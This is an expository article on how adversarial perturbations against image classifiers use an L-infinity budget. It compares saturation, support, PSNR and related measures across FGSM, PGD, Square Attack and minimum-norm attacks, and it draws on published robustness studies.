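# How much of the L-infinity budget adversarial perturbations use, and what saturated and sparse patterns imply

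## What an L-infinity budget limits and how its use is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns images. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph the classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. The pattern is called the adversarial perturbation, written δ, and equals the altered image minus the original. It has one number per coordinate, meaning one colour channel of one pixel, so a 32 by 32 image with three colour channels has 3,072 coordinates. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a level.

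An attacker who could redraw the whole picture could easily change its label, so researchers limit how much the picture may change. A very common limit is the L-infinity budget, ε, which is the most that any coordinate may change. A budget of 8/255 lets each coordinate rise or fall by up to 8 levels.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies a limit of this kind by the precision of the data. An 8-bit file discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not give different answers to two images if they differ at every coordinate by less than the file can record. That argument covers only very small budgets. A budget of eight levels is well above the file's precision and needs another justification, usually that people still see the same picture. The paper uses a quarter of the full range on MNIST, a set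 of handwritten digits, because nearly all the pixels are either ink or no ink and people can easily read the altered digits.

An L-infinity budget caps the change to each value separately. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it doesn't limit how many pixels change. For example, a budget of 8 levels allows a perturbation that moves every value in the image by 8, as well as one that moves a single value by 3.

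### Four norms

Papers measure the size of perturbations with four norms. To see how they differ, suppose an attacker changes four values by 8, 2, −2 and 0 levels.

- The L0 norm is the number of coordinates that change at all, here 3.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 8 + 2 + 2 = 12.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, √(64 + 4 + 4), or about 8.5. It is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
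- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 8.

(L0 is not a norm in the strict sense, since doubling every change leaves it at 3, but the name has stuck.)

Each of these numbers leaves something out. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, notes that L0 counts the altered pixels but does not measure how much they change, and that L2 can stay small when many pixels change a little. L1 does not guarantee sparse perturbations, meaning ones that touch few coordinates, despite its reputation for producing them. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) points to an L1 attack that finds non-sparse perturbations, and uses L0 for that reason.

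Zhong and colleagues also list the usual budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes: 360 for L0, 24 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Moving all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 gives an L1 norm of about 96, roughly four times the usual L1 budget, and an L2 norm of about 1.7, roughly three and a half times the usual L2 budget. To stay within the L2 budget, an attacker could move at most 254 coordinates that far, about 8% of them.

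A perturbation that changes every coordinate by 8/255 has the same L-infinity norm at any image size, but its L2 norm grows with the image and is about 16 for a 299 by 299 colour image. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the combined effect of many small changes on a model can also grow with the number of coordinates, even though the largest change does not.

Counts of changed coordinates also need a convention for colour. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three channels differs. An older sparse attack, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, counts each channel separately, so one pixel can add 3 to the total. An attack that alters one channel in each of 102 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image changes 10% of the pixels but 3.3% of the coordinates, and a paper could report either figure as "sparsity".

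### Three ways to leave budget unused

If ε is 8 levels, an attacker who uses the whole budget moves every coordinate by exactly +8 or −8. With four coordinates, an attacker could use less of it by changing few coordinates and taking each to the limit, as in (8, 0, 0, 0), changing many and keeping each below the limit, as in (4, −4, 4, −4), or changing few and keeping those below the limit too, as in (4, 0, 0, 0).

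The largest change is 8 for both (8, 0, 0, 0) and the fully saturated (8, −8, 8, −8), so a paper that reports only that figure does not distinguish them. Reporting only the budget is even less informative, because (4, 0, 0, 0) also fits a budget of 8.

An L-infinity budget allows an attack to leave pixels unchanged, though papers sometimes treat dense perturbations as part of the constraint. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes L-infinity attacks as changing each pixel only slightly but having to change all of them. This fits many popular attacks. On CIFAR-10, *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 70% of the perturbation values produced by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, were exactly at the limit. The density comes from how the attack searches, and a different search under the same ε can leave most of the image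 unchanged.

Four measures between them separate the cases.

The saturation share is the fraction of all coordinates changed by exactly +ε or −ε. The support share is the fraction changed at all. A perturbation is sparse when its support share is small and dense when it is near one.

Mean squared use, written u, is the average of (δ/ε)² over all coordinates. The squared ratio is 1 for a saturated coordinate, 0 for an unchanged one and between 0 and 1 for any other, so u is at least the saturation share and at most the support share.

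Effective support is the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses it to describe how widely an attack spreads its changes. If k coordinates change equally and the rest don't change, effective support equals k. For (8, 2, −2, 0) it is 144/72 = 2, so these three unequal changes are about as spread out as two equal ones. Halving every change cuts u to a quarter but doesn't affect effective support, so the two measures are useful together. The paper also reports the share of the total absolute change that falls in the top 1% of coordinates. This share is 1% if all coordinates change equally and 100% if fewer than 1% of them change.

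| Changes (levels), ε = 8 | Largest change | Saturation share | Support share | u | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, −8, 8, −8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8, 2, −2, 0 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4, −4, 4, −4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |

No single column tells all five rows apart. Mean squared use and effective support together do.

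All of these measures ignore the signs of the pixel changes, which strongly affect whether a perturbation works. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with random noise of +ε or −ε at every pixel, which uses the full budget apart from any clipping. The network still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial perturbations instead. Random signs tend to cancel in their effect on the model, so a perturbation can have u = 1 and still do little harm.

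### PSNR as a reading of budget use

Few papers report u, but many report peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), a study of attacks on compressed images, uses it to quantify perceptual distortion. PSNR compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared change (MSE), and a higher value means a smaller change:

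PSNR = 10 log10(255² / MSE)

With ε in levels, the mean squared change is ε² times u, straight from the definition of u. Substituting gives

PSNR = 20 log10(255/ε) − 10 log10(u)

The budget fixes the left-hand term, and the right-hand term adds decibels for whatever part of the budget the attack leaves unused. At full saturation the right-hand term is zero, and PSNR is at its minimum for the budget: 36.1 dB at ε = 4, 30.1 dB at ε = 8 and 24.0 dB at ε = 16. Halving u adds 3 dB, and halving ε at the same u adds 6 dB.

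Some reference patterns on a 32 by 32 colour image with ε = 8:

| Pattern | Saturation share | Support share | u | Effective support | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate at ±8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3,072 | 30.1 |
| Uniform random noise from −8 to 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | about 2,304 | 34.8 |
| Every coordinate at ±2 | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 | 3,072 | 42.1 |
| 6.25% of coordinates at ±8 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 192 | 42.1 |
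| 1% of coordinates at ±8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 31 | 50.1 |

A reader can also use the formula to calculate u from a paper's stated budget and PSNR. For example, a PSNR of 36.1 dB at ε = 8 is 6 dB above the floor, so u is about a quarter.

Averaging PSNR across images can make an attack look much gentler than it typically is, because a few barely changed images can raise the mean substantially. For example, if one image is fully saturated at ε = 8 and another has 1% of its coordinates saturated, their PSNRs are 30.1 and 50.1 dB. The mean of 40.1 dB would correspond to a u of about 0.1, but the true average of u over the pair is 0.505, which corresponds to 33.0 dB. Other processing can also affect PSNR. Some of the attacks in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* compress the image before perturbing it, so a PSNR measured against the uncompressed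 original would also include the compression loss.

How much PSNR reveals about the pattern depends on where it lands. Close to the floor it reveals a lot. If 70% of coordinates are at the limit, u lies between 0.7 and 1, and PSNR at ε = 8 has to fall between 30.1 and 31.6 dB. Well above the floor, it reveals very little. Changing every coordinate by 2 levels and changing 6.25% of them by 8 levels both give a mean squared change of 4, hence 42.1 dB in both cases. One is a faint haze over all 1,024 pixels. The other could be 64 pixels altered in all three channels, and those 64 could lie scattered across the image or form a solid 8 by 8 block without moving PSNR at all. (Nor would the block show up in the saturation share, the support share or effective support, none of which depends on position.)

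### SSIM and LPIPS

Two other image-similarity measures are common in this literature, and both depend on the image as well as on δ. Wang and colleagues give both formulas.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, slides a small window over the two images and compares local statistics. Within each window it multiplies two fractions. One compares the mean brightness of the two patches. The other is

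(2σxy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)

where σx² and σy² are the variances of the original and altered patches, σxy is their covariance, and C2 is a small constant, commonly (0.03 × 255)² or about 58.5. The final score is the average over windows, and 1 means identical images.

Random ±8 noise with an average of zero gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB on both a flat patch and a busy one, but the fraction differs. On a perfectly flat patch, such as clear sky, the original variance and the covariance are both 0 and the new variance is 64, so the fraction is 58.5/122.5, or about 0.48. On a busy patch with a variance of 1,000, the fraction is about 2,058/2,122, or 0.97.

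Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing both through a pretrained neural network. It normalises the internal features at several layers, takes the squared differences between the two images at each position, weights them with values fitted to human judgements, and adds them up. Zero means no measured difference, and larger values mean less similar images. Wang and colleagues state that LPIPS tracks human perception better than SSIM does.

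Whether a person would notice a change has to be tested with viewers, because neither score measures it. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Walking on the Edge* that measuring imperceptibility may be as hard as classification.

### Clipping and rounding

So far δ has been whatever the attacker's arithmetic produced. An image file is more restrictive, and the restrictions change every measure above.

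Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. Croce and Hein combine that range with the budget, so a coordinate with value x may end anywhere from max(0, x − ε) to min(255, x + ε). With ε = 8, a value of 250 can fall by 8 to 242 but rise by only 5 to 255, and a value of 255 cannot rise.

A saturation share below one may therefore mean that the attack made smaller changes than the budget allowed, or that the valid pixel range prevented larger ones. MNIST is the extreme case because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. If the useful direction of change were independent of a pixel's colour, clipping would cancel about half the changes. An attack that used the full budget wherever it could would then have a saturation share near 0.5 and a PSNR 3 dB above the floor. The effect would be milder in photographs with large blown-out skies or deep shadows. For images with many pixels near black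 or white, a fairer measure would compare each change with the largest change allowed in that direction.

Carlini and Wagner tested three ways to keep pixel values within the valid range. The simplest clips the image after every step, which can disturb optimisers that carry momentum between steps. The second clips inside the function that the attack minimises, but a coordinate can then drift far past the maximum and get stuck, because small changes beyond the limit don't affect the result. The third replaces each pixel value with a smooth function of a new variable, ½(tanh(w) + 1), whose output always lies between 0 and 1. For the best objective functions they tried, the choice of method made comparatively little difference to the quality of results.

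Attacks usually compute with real numbers, but an 8-bit file stores only whole levels. Rounding to the nearest level erases any change smaller than half a level. A perturbation of 0.4 levels at every coordinate has a support share of 1 and a PSNR of 56.1 dB before rounding, but the saved file is identical to the original. At 0.6 levels, rounding increases every change to a full level and lowers PSNR from 52.6 to 48.1 dB.

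Not all software rounds to the nearest level. *DMS* (2024), a paper on attacks that still work after the image is saved, also lists rounding up and truncation, and reports that the lost precision affects attack success. Truncation affects increases and decreases unequally. Raising a value from 100 to 100.9 leaves the saved value at 100, while lowering it to 99.9 changes the saved value to 99.

Rounding does not change saturated coordinates when the budget is a whole number of levels, such as 8, because a whole number plus or minus 8 is still a whole number. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* lists budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 on what appears to be a 0-to-1 scale, equal to 2.55 and 5.1 levels. Rounding would turn a change of 2.55 into 3, which exceeds the budget. It would turn 5.1 into 5, so no coordinates would count as saturated under a strict test. Rounding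 uniform noise from −8 to 8 puts about 6% of coordinates exactly on the limit, where there were none before, and returns about another 6% to their original pixel values.

Rounding to whole pixel levels matters more when the changes are small. Carlini and Wagner found that it rarely affects a single-step attack with a budget of a tenth of the pixel range, or about 25 levels. Their own attacks make much smaller changes, so they round the result and, if it no longer fools the model, adjust one pixel value at a time until it does. In an extreme ImageNet case, they fooled a classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. One level is the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store, and changing every pixel value by one level gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 48.1 dB.

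Zhang and colleagues show that the effect of rounding depends on the size of the changes. When typical changes are much larger than a level, the rounding error is spread evenly between minus half a level and plus half a level, and it adds 1/12 of a squared level to the mean squared change. This error is negligible beside a saturated perturbation, since on its own it would give a PSNR of 58.9 dB. When typical changes are much smaller than a level, rounding erases them. For 299 by 299 colour images with pixel values from 0 to 1, they found that a single update mostly vanishes if its L2 norm is below about 0.1, which is an average change of roughly a twentieth of a level per coordinate. An attack that rounds after every step therefore loses most of such an update.

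They ran an L2 version of projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack, for 100 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Within an L2 distance of 1, it fooled the model on 61% of the images with real-valued output and on none with rounded output. Their own attack averaged a distance of 1.43 when they rounded once at the end, 0.32 when they rounded after every step so that later steps could compensate, and 0.28 when they also adjusted the step length to allow for rounding. The file format's rounding therefore affects dense perturbations made of very small changes the most, and figures for such perturbations are hard to trust unless they were measured on the saved image.

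## Sign-gradient attacks: why most coordinates reach the limit

Many popular attacks push most coordinates to the limit, +ε or −ε. A short calculation with the model's loss shows why. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker with full access to the model can compute the gradient of the loss, g, whose entry gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as coordinate i rises.

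### The fast gradient sign method

For small changes, the loss rises by about g·δ, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all coordinates. An attacker who relies on this approximation has to solve

maximise g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ, with every δᵢ between −ε and +ε

This problem is a linear programme, because the quantity to maximise and the limits are linear. Moon, An and Song (2019) point out in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* that it has a solution at an extreme point of the permitted region. The region here is a cube with one dimension per coordinate, and its extreme points are the corners, where every coordinate is +ε or −ε.

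Finding the right corner is easy because the limit on each coordinate doesn't depend on the others. If gᵢ is positive, gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is largest at −ε. Either way the coordinate adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this formula as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. Suppose ε is 8 and the gradient at four coordinates is (5, 0.01, −0.3, 0). FGSM changes them by (8, 8, −8, 0), and the predicted rise in the loss is 40 + 0.08 + 2.4 + 0 = 42.48. The second coordinate contributes about 0.2% of that rise, yet it moves as far as the first. Leaving it unchanged would not let the attacker change another coordinate by more, because an L-infinity budget limits each coordinate separately. Changing the fourth coordinate would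 not affect the predicted loss, and FGSM leaves it unchanged under the usual convention that sign(0) = 0.

Under other Lp norms, coordinates with larger gradients should move further. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives the best perturbation for a general Lp budget and finds that each coordinate changes in proportion to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For L2 the power is 1, so the second coordinate in the example would move 500 times less than the first. As p grows towards infinity, the power falls to zero, and any nonzero number to the power zero is 1, so all coordinates with a nonzero gradient move equally far.

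For a linear classifier, the calculation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on FGSM examples with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range.

FGSM saturates every coordinate that has a nonzero gradient and room to move, so its PSNR is at or near the floor for its budget. A common variant uses less. It starts from uniform random noise inside the cube, takes one sign step of length α from there, and clips the result to the budget. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, gives the recommended settings as ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255. Only starting points within 10 levels of the limit ahead of them reach it, which is 62.5% of them, and the rest end up spread evenly between 2 and 8 levels. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast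 Adversarial Training*, derived the expected squared length of these perturbations. Written as mean squared use, with a for α/ε, their formula is

u = 1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6

With no step (a = 0), this gives 1/3, the value for uniform noise. At the recommended step, it gives 0.79, or 31.1 dB. The value u reaches 1 only when the step is 2ε, the full width of the cube.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the sign step several times and recomputes the gradient each time. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out the loop:

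1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. Take its sign, multiply by a step length α, and add the result to δ.
3. Clip δ so that every coordinate stays within ±ε and every pixel value stays valid.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then return the δ that gave the highest loss.

With ε = 8 and a step of 2 levels, a coordinate that starts at 0 reaches the limit after four positive signs in a row. A fifth would take it to 10, but clipping brings it back to 8. A negative sign then moves it to 6, and the next positive sign returns it to 8. Because clipping discards the overshoot, a coordinate with a mostly steady sign spends much of its time at the limit.

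A toy model with made-up probabilities illustrates how often a coordinate sits at the limit. The step is still 2 and the limit 8, and the gradient's sign favours moving up 80% of the time, independently at each step. Over a long run, the coordinate must move from 6 up to 8 as often as it moves from 8 down to 6. Since upward moves are four times as likely as downward ones, it must spend four times as long at 8 as at 6. The same ratio holds between 6 and 4, and so on down to −8. The coordinate therefore spends about 75% of its time at 8, 19% at 6, 5% at 4 and very little below that.

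| Sign agreement | Time at favoured limit | Time at either limit | u | PSNR at ε = 8 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 22% | 0.42 | 33.9 |
| 60% | 34% | 36% | 0.55 | 32.7 |
| 80% | 75% | 75% | 0.87 | 30.7 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.98 | 30.2 |

Even a coordinate whose sign is equally likely to be positive or negative at each step is at a limit 22% of the time. In a real attack, gradient signs at neighbouring steps are unlikely to be independent, because the image changes only slightly between them, so the actual percentages probably differ.

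These figures describe long runs, but PGD runs are often short. At 80% agreement, the coordinate gains 1.2 levels per step on average and takes about 7 steps to get from 0 to 8. At 60%, it gains 0.4 levels per step and takes about 20 steps.

Saturation also depends on the step length. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes 40-step PGD with a step of ε/40 when the attack starts from the original image. A coordinate then reaches the limit only if all 40 signs agree. In the toy model with 80% agreement, about one coordinate in 7,500 does so, and the typical coordinate ends at 0.6ε. When the attack starts from random noise, the paper doubles the step to 2ε/40 so that every pixel can reach every permitted value. A step of 2ε would put every coordinate with a nonzero gradient at one limit or the other after each step, unless clipping to the pixel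 range stopped it short. "40-step PGD" can therefore produce almost no saturation or nearly full saturation, depending on the step length, which papers often give only in an appendix.

### Saturation measured step by step

In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how saturation builds up. They used a budget of 8/255 to attack a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images to resist them. They compared ordinary PGD with two versions that replace the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, multiplied by a large step size, and tuned the step sizes of all three.

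| | PGD (sign) | PGD (raw gradient) | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the limit after step 1 | 31.7% | 24.2% | 34.5% |
| After step 2 | 52.5% | 39.6% | 52.5% |
| After step 3 | 74.5% | 47.8% | 60.1% |
| After step 4 | 78.1% | 52.2% | 64.3% |
| After step 5 | 83.2% | 55.3% | 67.0% |
| After step 6 | 85.0% | 57.4% | 69.0% |
| After step 7 | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| Model accuracy after step 7 | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% |

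Raw-gradient PGD is the weakest of the three attacks, meaning it lowers model accuracy the least. It also saturates least, leaving many coordinates near their starting value of zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that the sign function helps PGD because it moves more coordinates to the limit. They support this with a theorem that, for a network with one hidden layer, bounds the gain in loss at each step by an expression that grows with the change in the perturbation.

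RGD, the paper's own method, complicates that explanation. It keeps an unclipped running total of the raw gradients and clips only the copy used to compute the next gradient and produce the final image. A coordinate whose total has reached 20 levels therefore stays at the limit through several steps in the opposite direction, whereas ordinary PGD would have discarded the excess. RGD ends with 16 percentage points less saturation than PGD and still fools the model slightly more often. It matched or beat PGD in all 19 comparisons across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, by at most 1.15 points.

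So a higher saturation share doesn't by itself make an attack stronger. One network wouldn't be enough to support my reading of the small gaps, but they fit the four-coordinate example above, where a coordinate with a tiny gradient changes by its full allowance and contributes almost nothing.

### What AutoAttack leaves below the limit

Wang and colleagues counted the changes in 1,000 successful examples from AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of them variants of PGD.

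| Size of change (levels) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.43% | 42.23% |
| 3 | 8.40% | 18.47% |
| 2 | 6.46% | 13.59% |
| 1 | 6.14% | 12.51% |
| 0 | 8.57% | 13.20% |

The mean squared change is 12.3 squared levels on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 on ImageNet, so u is about 0.77 and 0.57. PSNR is about 37.2 and 38.5 dB, compared with a floor of 36.1 dB. The changes are widely spread, with an effective support of about 86% of all coordinates on CIFAR-10 and 77% on ImageNet.

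Wang and colleagues cite the 70.43% figure to justify using only +ε and −ε in their own attack, GreedyPixel. The ImageNet column supports that choice less well, since most of its components fell short of the limit. Both columns may also slightly overstate exact saturation. AutoAttack computes with real numbers, so a table of whole levels that adds up to 100% implies some rounding, and a change of 3.9 levels may have been counted as 4.

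Signs that keep changing are one likely reason for the shortfall. Take the toy model with a limit of 4 and steps of 1, which gives nine positions, as before. If every coordinate had 77% agreement, about 70% would be saturated, 21% would be at 3 levels, 6% at 2 and only 2% at 1, whereas the CIFAR-10 counts are nearly flat below the limit. A mixture in which 68% of coordinates had perfectly steady signs and 32% had coin-flip signs comes closer, with 75% saturated, about 7% at each of 3, 2 and 1 levels, and about 4% at 0. Raising the coin-flip group to two thirds roughly matches the ImageNet column. This is only suggestive, because AutoAttack adapts its step length as it runs, but it points to a split between coordinates with steady and changing signs more than to a general tendency to stop short of the limit.

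Both real columns have more zeros than the mixture predicts. Clipping at pixels that are already black or white would add zeros, and so would a gradient of exactly zero, for example at pixels that the model's preprocessing crops away. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) explains that the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss, can shrink until its largest entry is below the computer's numerical precision. The computer then stores the whole gradient as zero, and the sign step doesn't move any coordinate. A gradient entry that is tiny but still stored as nonzero doesn't cause this, because its sign is still +1 or −1.

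Early stopping can lower saturation much further. Suppose PGD starts from the original image with ε = 8 and steps of 2, and stops as soon as the model errs. If it succeeds after two steps, no coordinate has moved more than 4 levels. The saturation share is zero, u is at most 0.25, and PSNR is at least 36.1 dB. PGD can therefore look much gentler on an easily fooled model than on a resistant one.

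### Searching only the corners

Moon and colleagues ruled out the effect of early stopping by running PGD until it converged. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 levels, and most of the changes in their histogram are −8 or +8. They found a similar pattern on ImageNet.

This suggested a way to attack a model without its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's scores. Moon and colleagues restrict the search to corners, so the attacker only has to choose +ε or −ε for each coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image still has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to try, so their method switches a coordinate to +ε if that raises the loss, then undoes any switch whose reversal raises the loss further. To save queries, it starts with blocks of coordinates, 4 by 4 on CIFAR-10 and 32 by 32 on ImageNet, and later splits each block into four.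 Most attacks succeed before the blocks become very small, so the saturated perturbations are visibly blocky.

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the search fooled the model on 48.0% of images, using 1,261 queries on average. PGD, with 20 steps and access to the gradient, fooled it on 47.2%. On an undefended ImageNet model with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels), the search succeeded on 98.5% of images and PGD on 99.9%. With a budget of 0.01, the gap widened to 81.3% against 99.5%. The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that an attacker can do about as well while ignoring the inside of the cube, at least at that budget.

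*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches the corners at random. The attack begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random choice of +ε or −ε in every colour channel. At each iteration it picks a square at a random position, adds +2ε or −2ε to each channel inside it, and clips the result to the budget. A coordinate at −ε that receives +2ε moves to +ε, and one already at +ε stays there, so the perturbation never leaves the corners. The attack keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to an error. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

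Square Attack keeps every coordinate at ±ε from the first iteration to the last, except those too close to black or white to change by the full ε. Early stopping, changing signs and zero gradients therefore don't lower its share of saturated coordinates, though they can lower PGD's. Running Square Attack on a set of images would show how much clipping alone reduces saturation.

*An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) compared these two corner searches with three methods that can also use the inside of the cube. The attacks were targeted, meaning they had to make the model give one particular wrong label. The corner searches were generally the most effective, with Square Attack ahead on undefended networks and the method of Moon and colleagues ahead on adversarially trained ones. But at especially small budgets,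 a method that fits a quadratic model to the loss did better.

That exception is a little surprising, because the linear approximation should be most accurate when the budget is small. The more likely explanation is that flipping whole blocks between two values is a crude way to search when few perturbations work. The best perturbation may still be at a corner.

### Where the linear argument stops holding

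FGSM finds the best perturbation if the gradient is the same throughout the cube. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a coordinate's best value can lie below the limit. Suppose that moving one coordinate by δ levels changes the loss by δ − 0.1δ². The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM moves the coordinate to the limit of 8, where the loss has risen by 1.6. The loss peaks at 5, where it has risen by 2.5. PGD with steps of 2 moves the coordinate to 2, 4 and then 6, where the slope is negative, and then alternates between 4 and 6. It never reaches the limit, and the sign keeps changing because there is a real optimum inside the cube. If the curvature were twice as large, FGSM's step to 8 would leave the loss lower than at the start.

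Curvature can move the best perturbation away from the corners only when it bends the loss downwards. If the loss were convex, so that its slope never fell as a coordinate increased, some corner would still be the best choice, though not necessarily the one FGSM produces.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that the error of the linear approximation grows with the squared L2 length of the perturbation. The corners are the points of the cube furthest from the original image in L2 distance, so FGSM relies on the approximation where its error is largest. They measure how well the approximation holds by taking the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point in the cube. A cosine of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, and a value near 0 means that the first gives almost no information about the direction of the second.

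They tracked this cosine while training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. At first FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD, with the average loss under PGD at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around the 23rd epoch, the cosine dropped sharply. The network's accuracy on FGSM examples jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy on PGD examples fell from 40.1% to zero. FGSM still used the full budget, but the corner of the L-infinity ball it reached usually no longer fooled the network.

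Another of their experiments separated the effect of the signs PGD chooses from the effect of the values it leaves below the limit. They trained networks on PGD examples after pushing every coordinate out to +ε or −ε. These networks kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for networks trained on ordinary PGD examples, a difference well within the variation between runs. For training at this budget, the values that PGD left below the limit made no measurable difference. PGD improved on FGSM by recomputing the gradient several times, which gave it a better set of signs.

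## Minimum-norm attacks: why changes stay below the limit

FGSM and PGD look for the highest loss they can reach inside a fixed budget. The loss can go on rising after the label has changed, so that objective doesn't hold a coordinate below the limit if moving it further still helps. Minimum-norm attacks solve the reverse problem:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model giving x + δ a wrong label

Here x is the original image, ‖δ‖ is measured in whichever norm the attacker chooses, and ε does not appear in the problem. Once the label has changed, moving further only makes δ larger, so the smallest δ that works takes the image just to the decision boundary, where the label changes.

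### A worked example

For example, a linear classifier might score an image with four coordinates, each between 0 and 1, using weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Changing the first coordinate by 0.01 then moves the score by 0.04. The label changes once the score has moved by 0.16. If the attack has a budget, it is 8/255, or about 0.0314.

| Attack | Changes | Largest (levels) | Score moves by | u | Effective support | PSNR (dB) |
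|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign attack, full budget | 0.0314 at all four | 8.0 | 0.251 | 1 | 4 | 30.1 |
| Smallest L-infinity | 0.02 at all four | 5.1 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 4 | 34.0 |
| Smallest L2 | 0.0291, 0.0145, 0.0073, 0.0073 | 7.4 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 35.4 |
| Smallest L1, no limit | 0.04, 0, 0, 0 | 10.2 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 1 | 34.0 |
| Smallest L1 within the limit | 0.0314, 0.0173, 0, 0 | 8.0 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 34.9 |

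To find the L-infinity solution, suppose that no coordinate may move by more than t. The score can then move by at most 4t + 2t + t + t = 8t, so t must be at least 0.02. At that limit, every coordinate must move by the full 0.02. The resulting perturbation has the same pattern as the sign attack's but is about two thirds of the size.

Under the L2 norm, the best changes are again proportional to the gradient, which for a linear classifier is the vector of weights. The first change is 0.16 × 4/22, where 22 is the sum of the squared weights.

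The L1 norm counts a unit of change equally in every coordinate, so the smallest change under this norm falls entirely on the first coordinate, which has the largest weight. That coordinate would have to move 0.04, or 10.2 levels, which exceeds the limit. With the limit enforced, it stops at 0.0314 and contributes 0.1255 of the score. The second coordinate contributes the remaining 0.0345 by moving 0.0173.

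The choice of norm determines the perturbation's shape, and its size depends on the stopping rule. All three minimum-norm solutions that respect the limit are smaller than the sign attack's perturbation, but two of them change every coordinate, so a small perturbation need not be sparse. The L2 solution has the highest PSNR because PSNR depends only on the L2 norm.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended the L2 calculation to neural networks. The attack treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the smallest L2 step to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from the new image until the label changes. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to each rival class and moves toward the nearest. Because the steps often end on the boundary, the attack multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

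Because each step is proportional to a gradient, nearly every coordinate changes, but few change by much. The paper also gives an L-infinity version, which moves every coordinate the same distance, as in the second row of the table.

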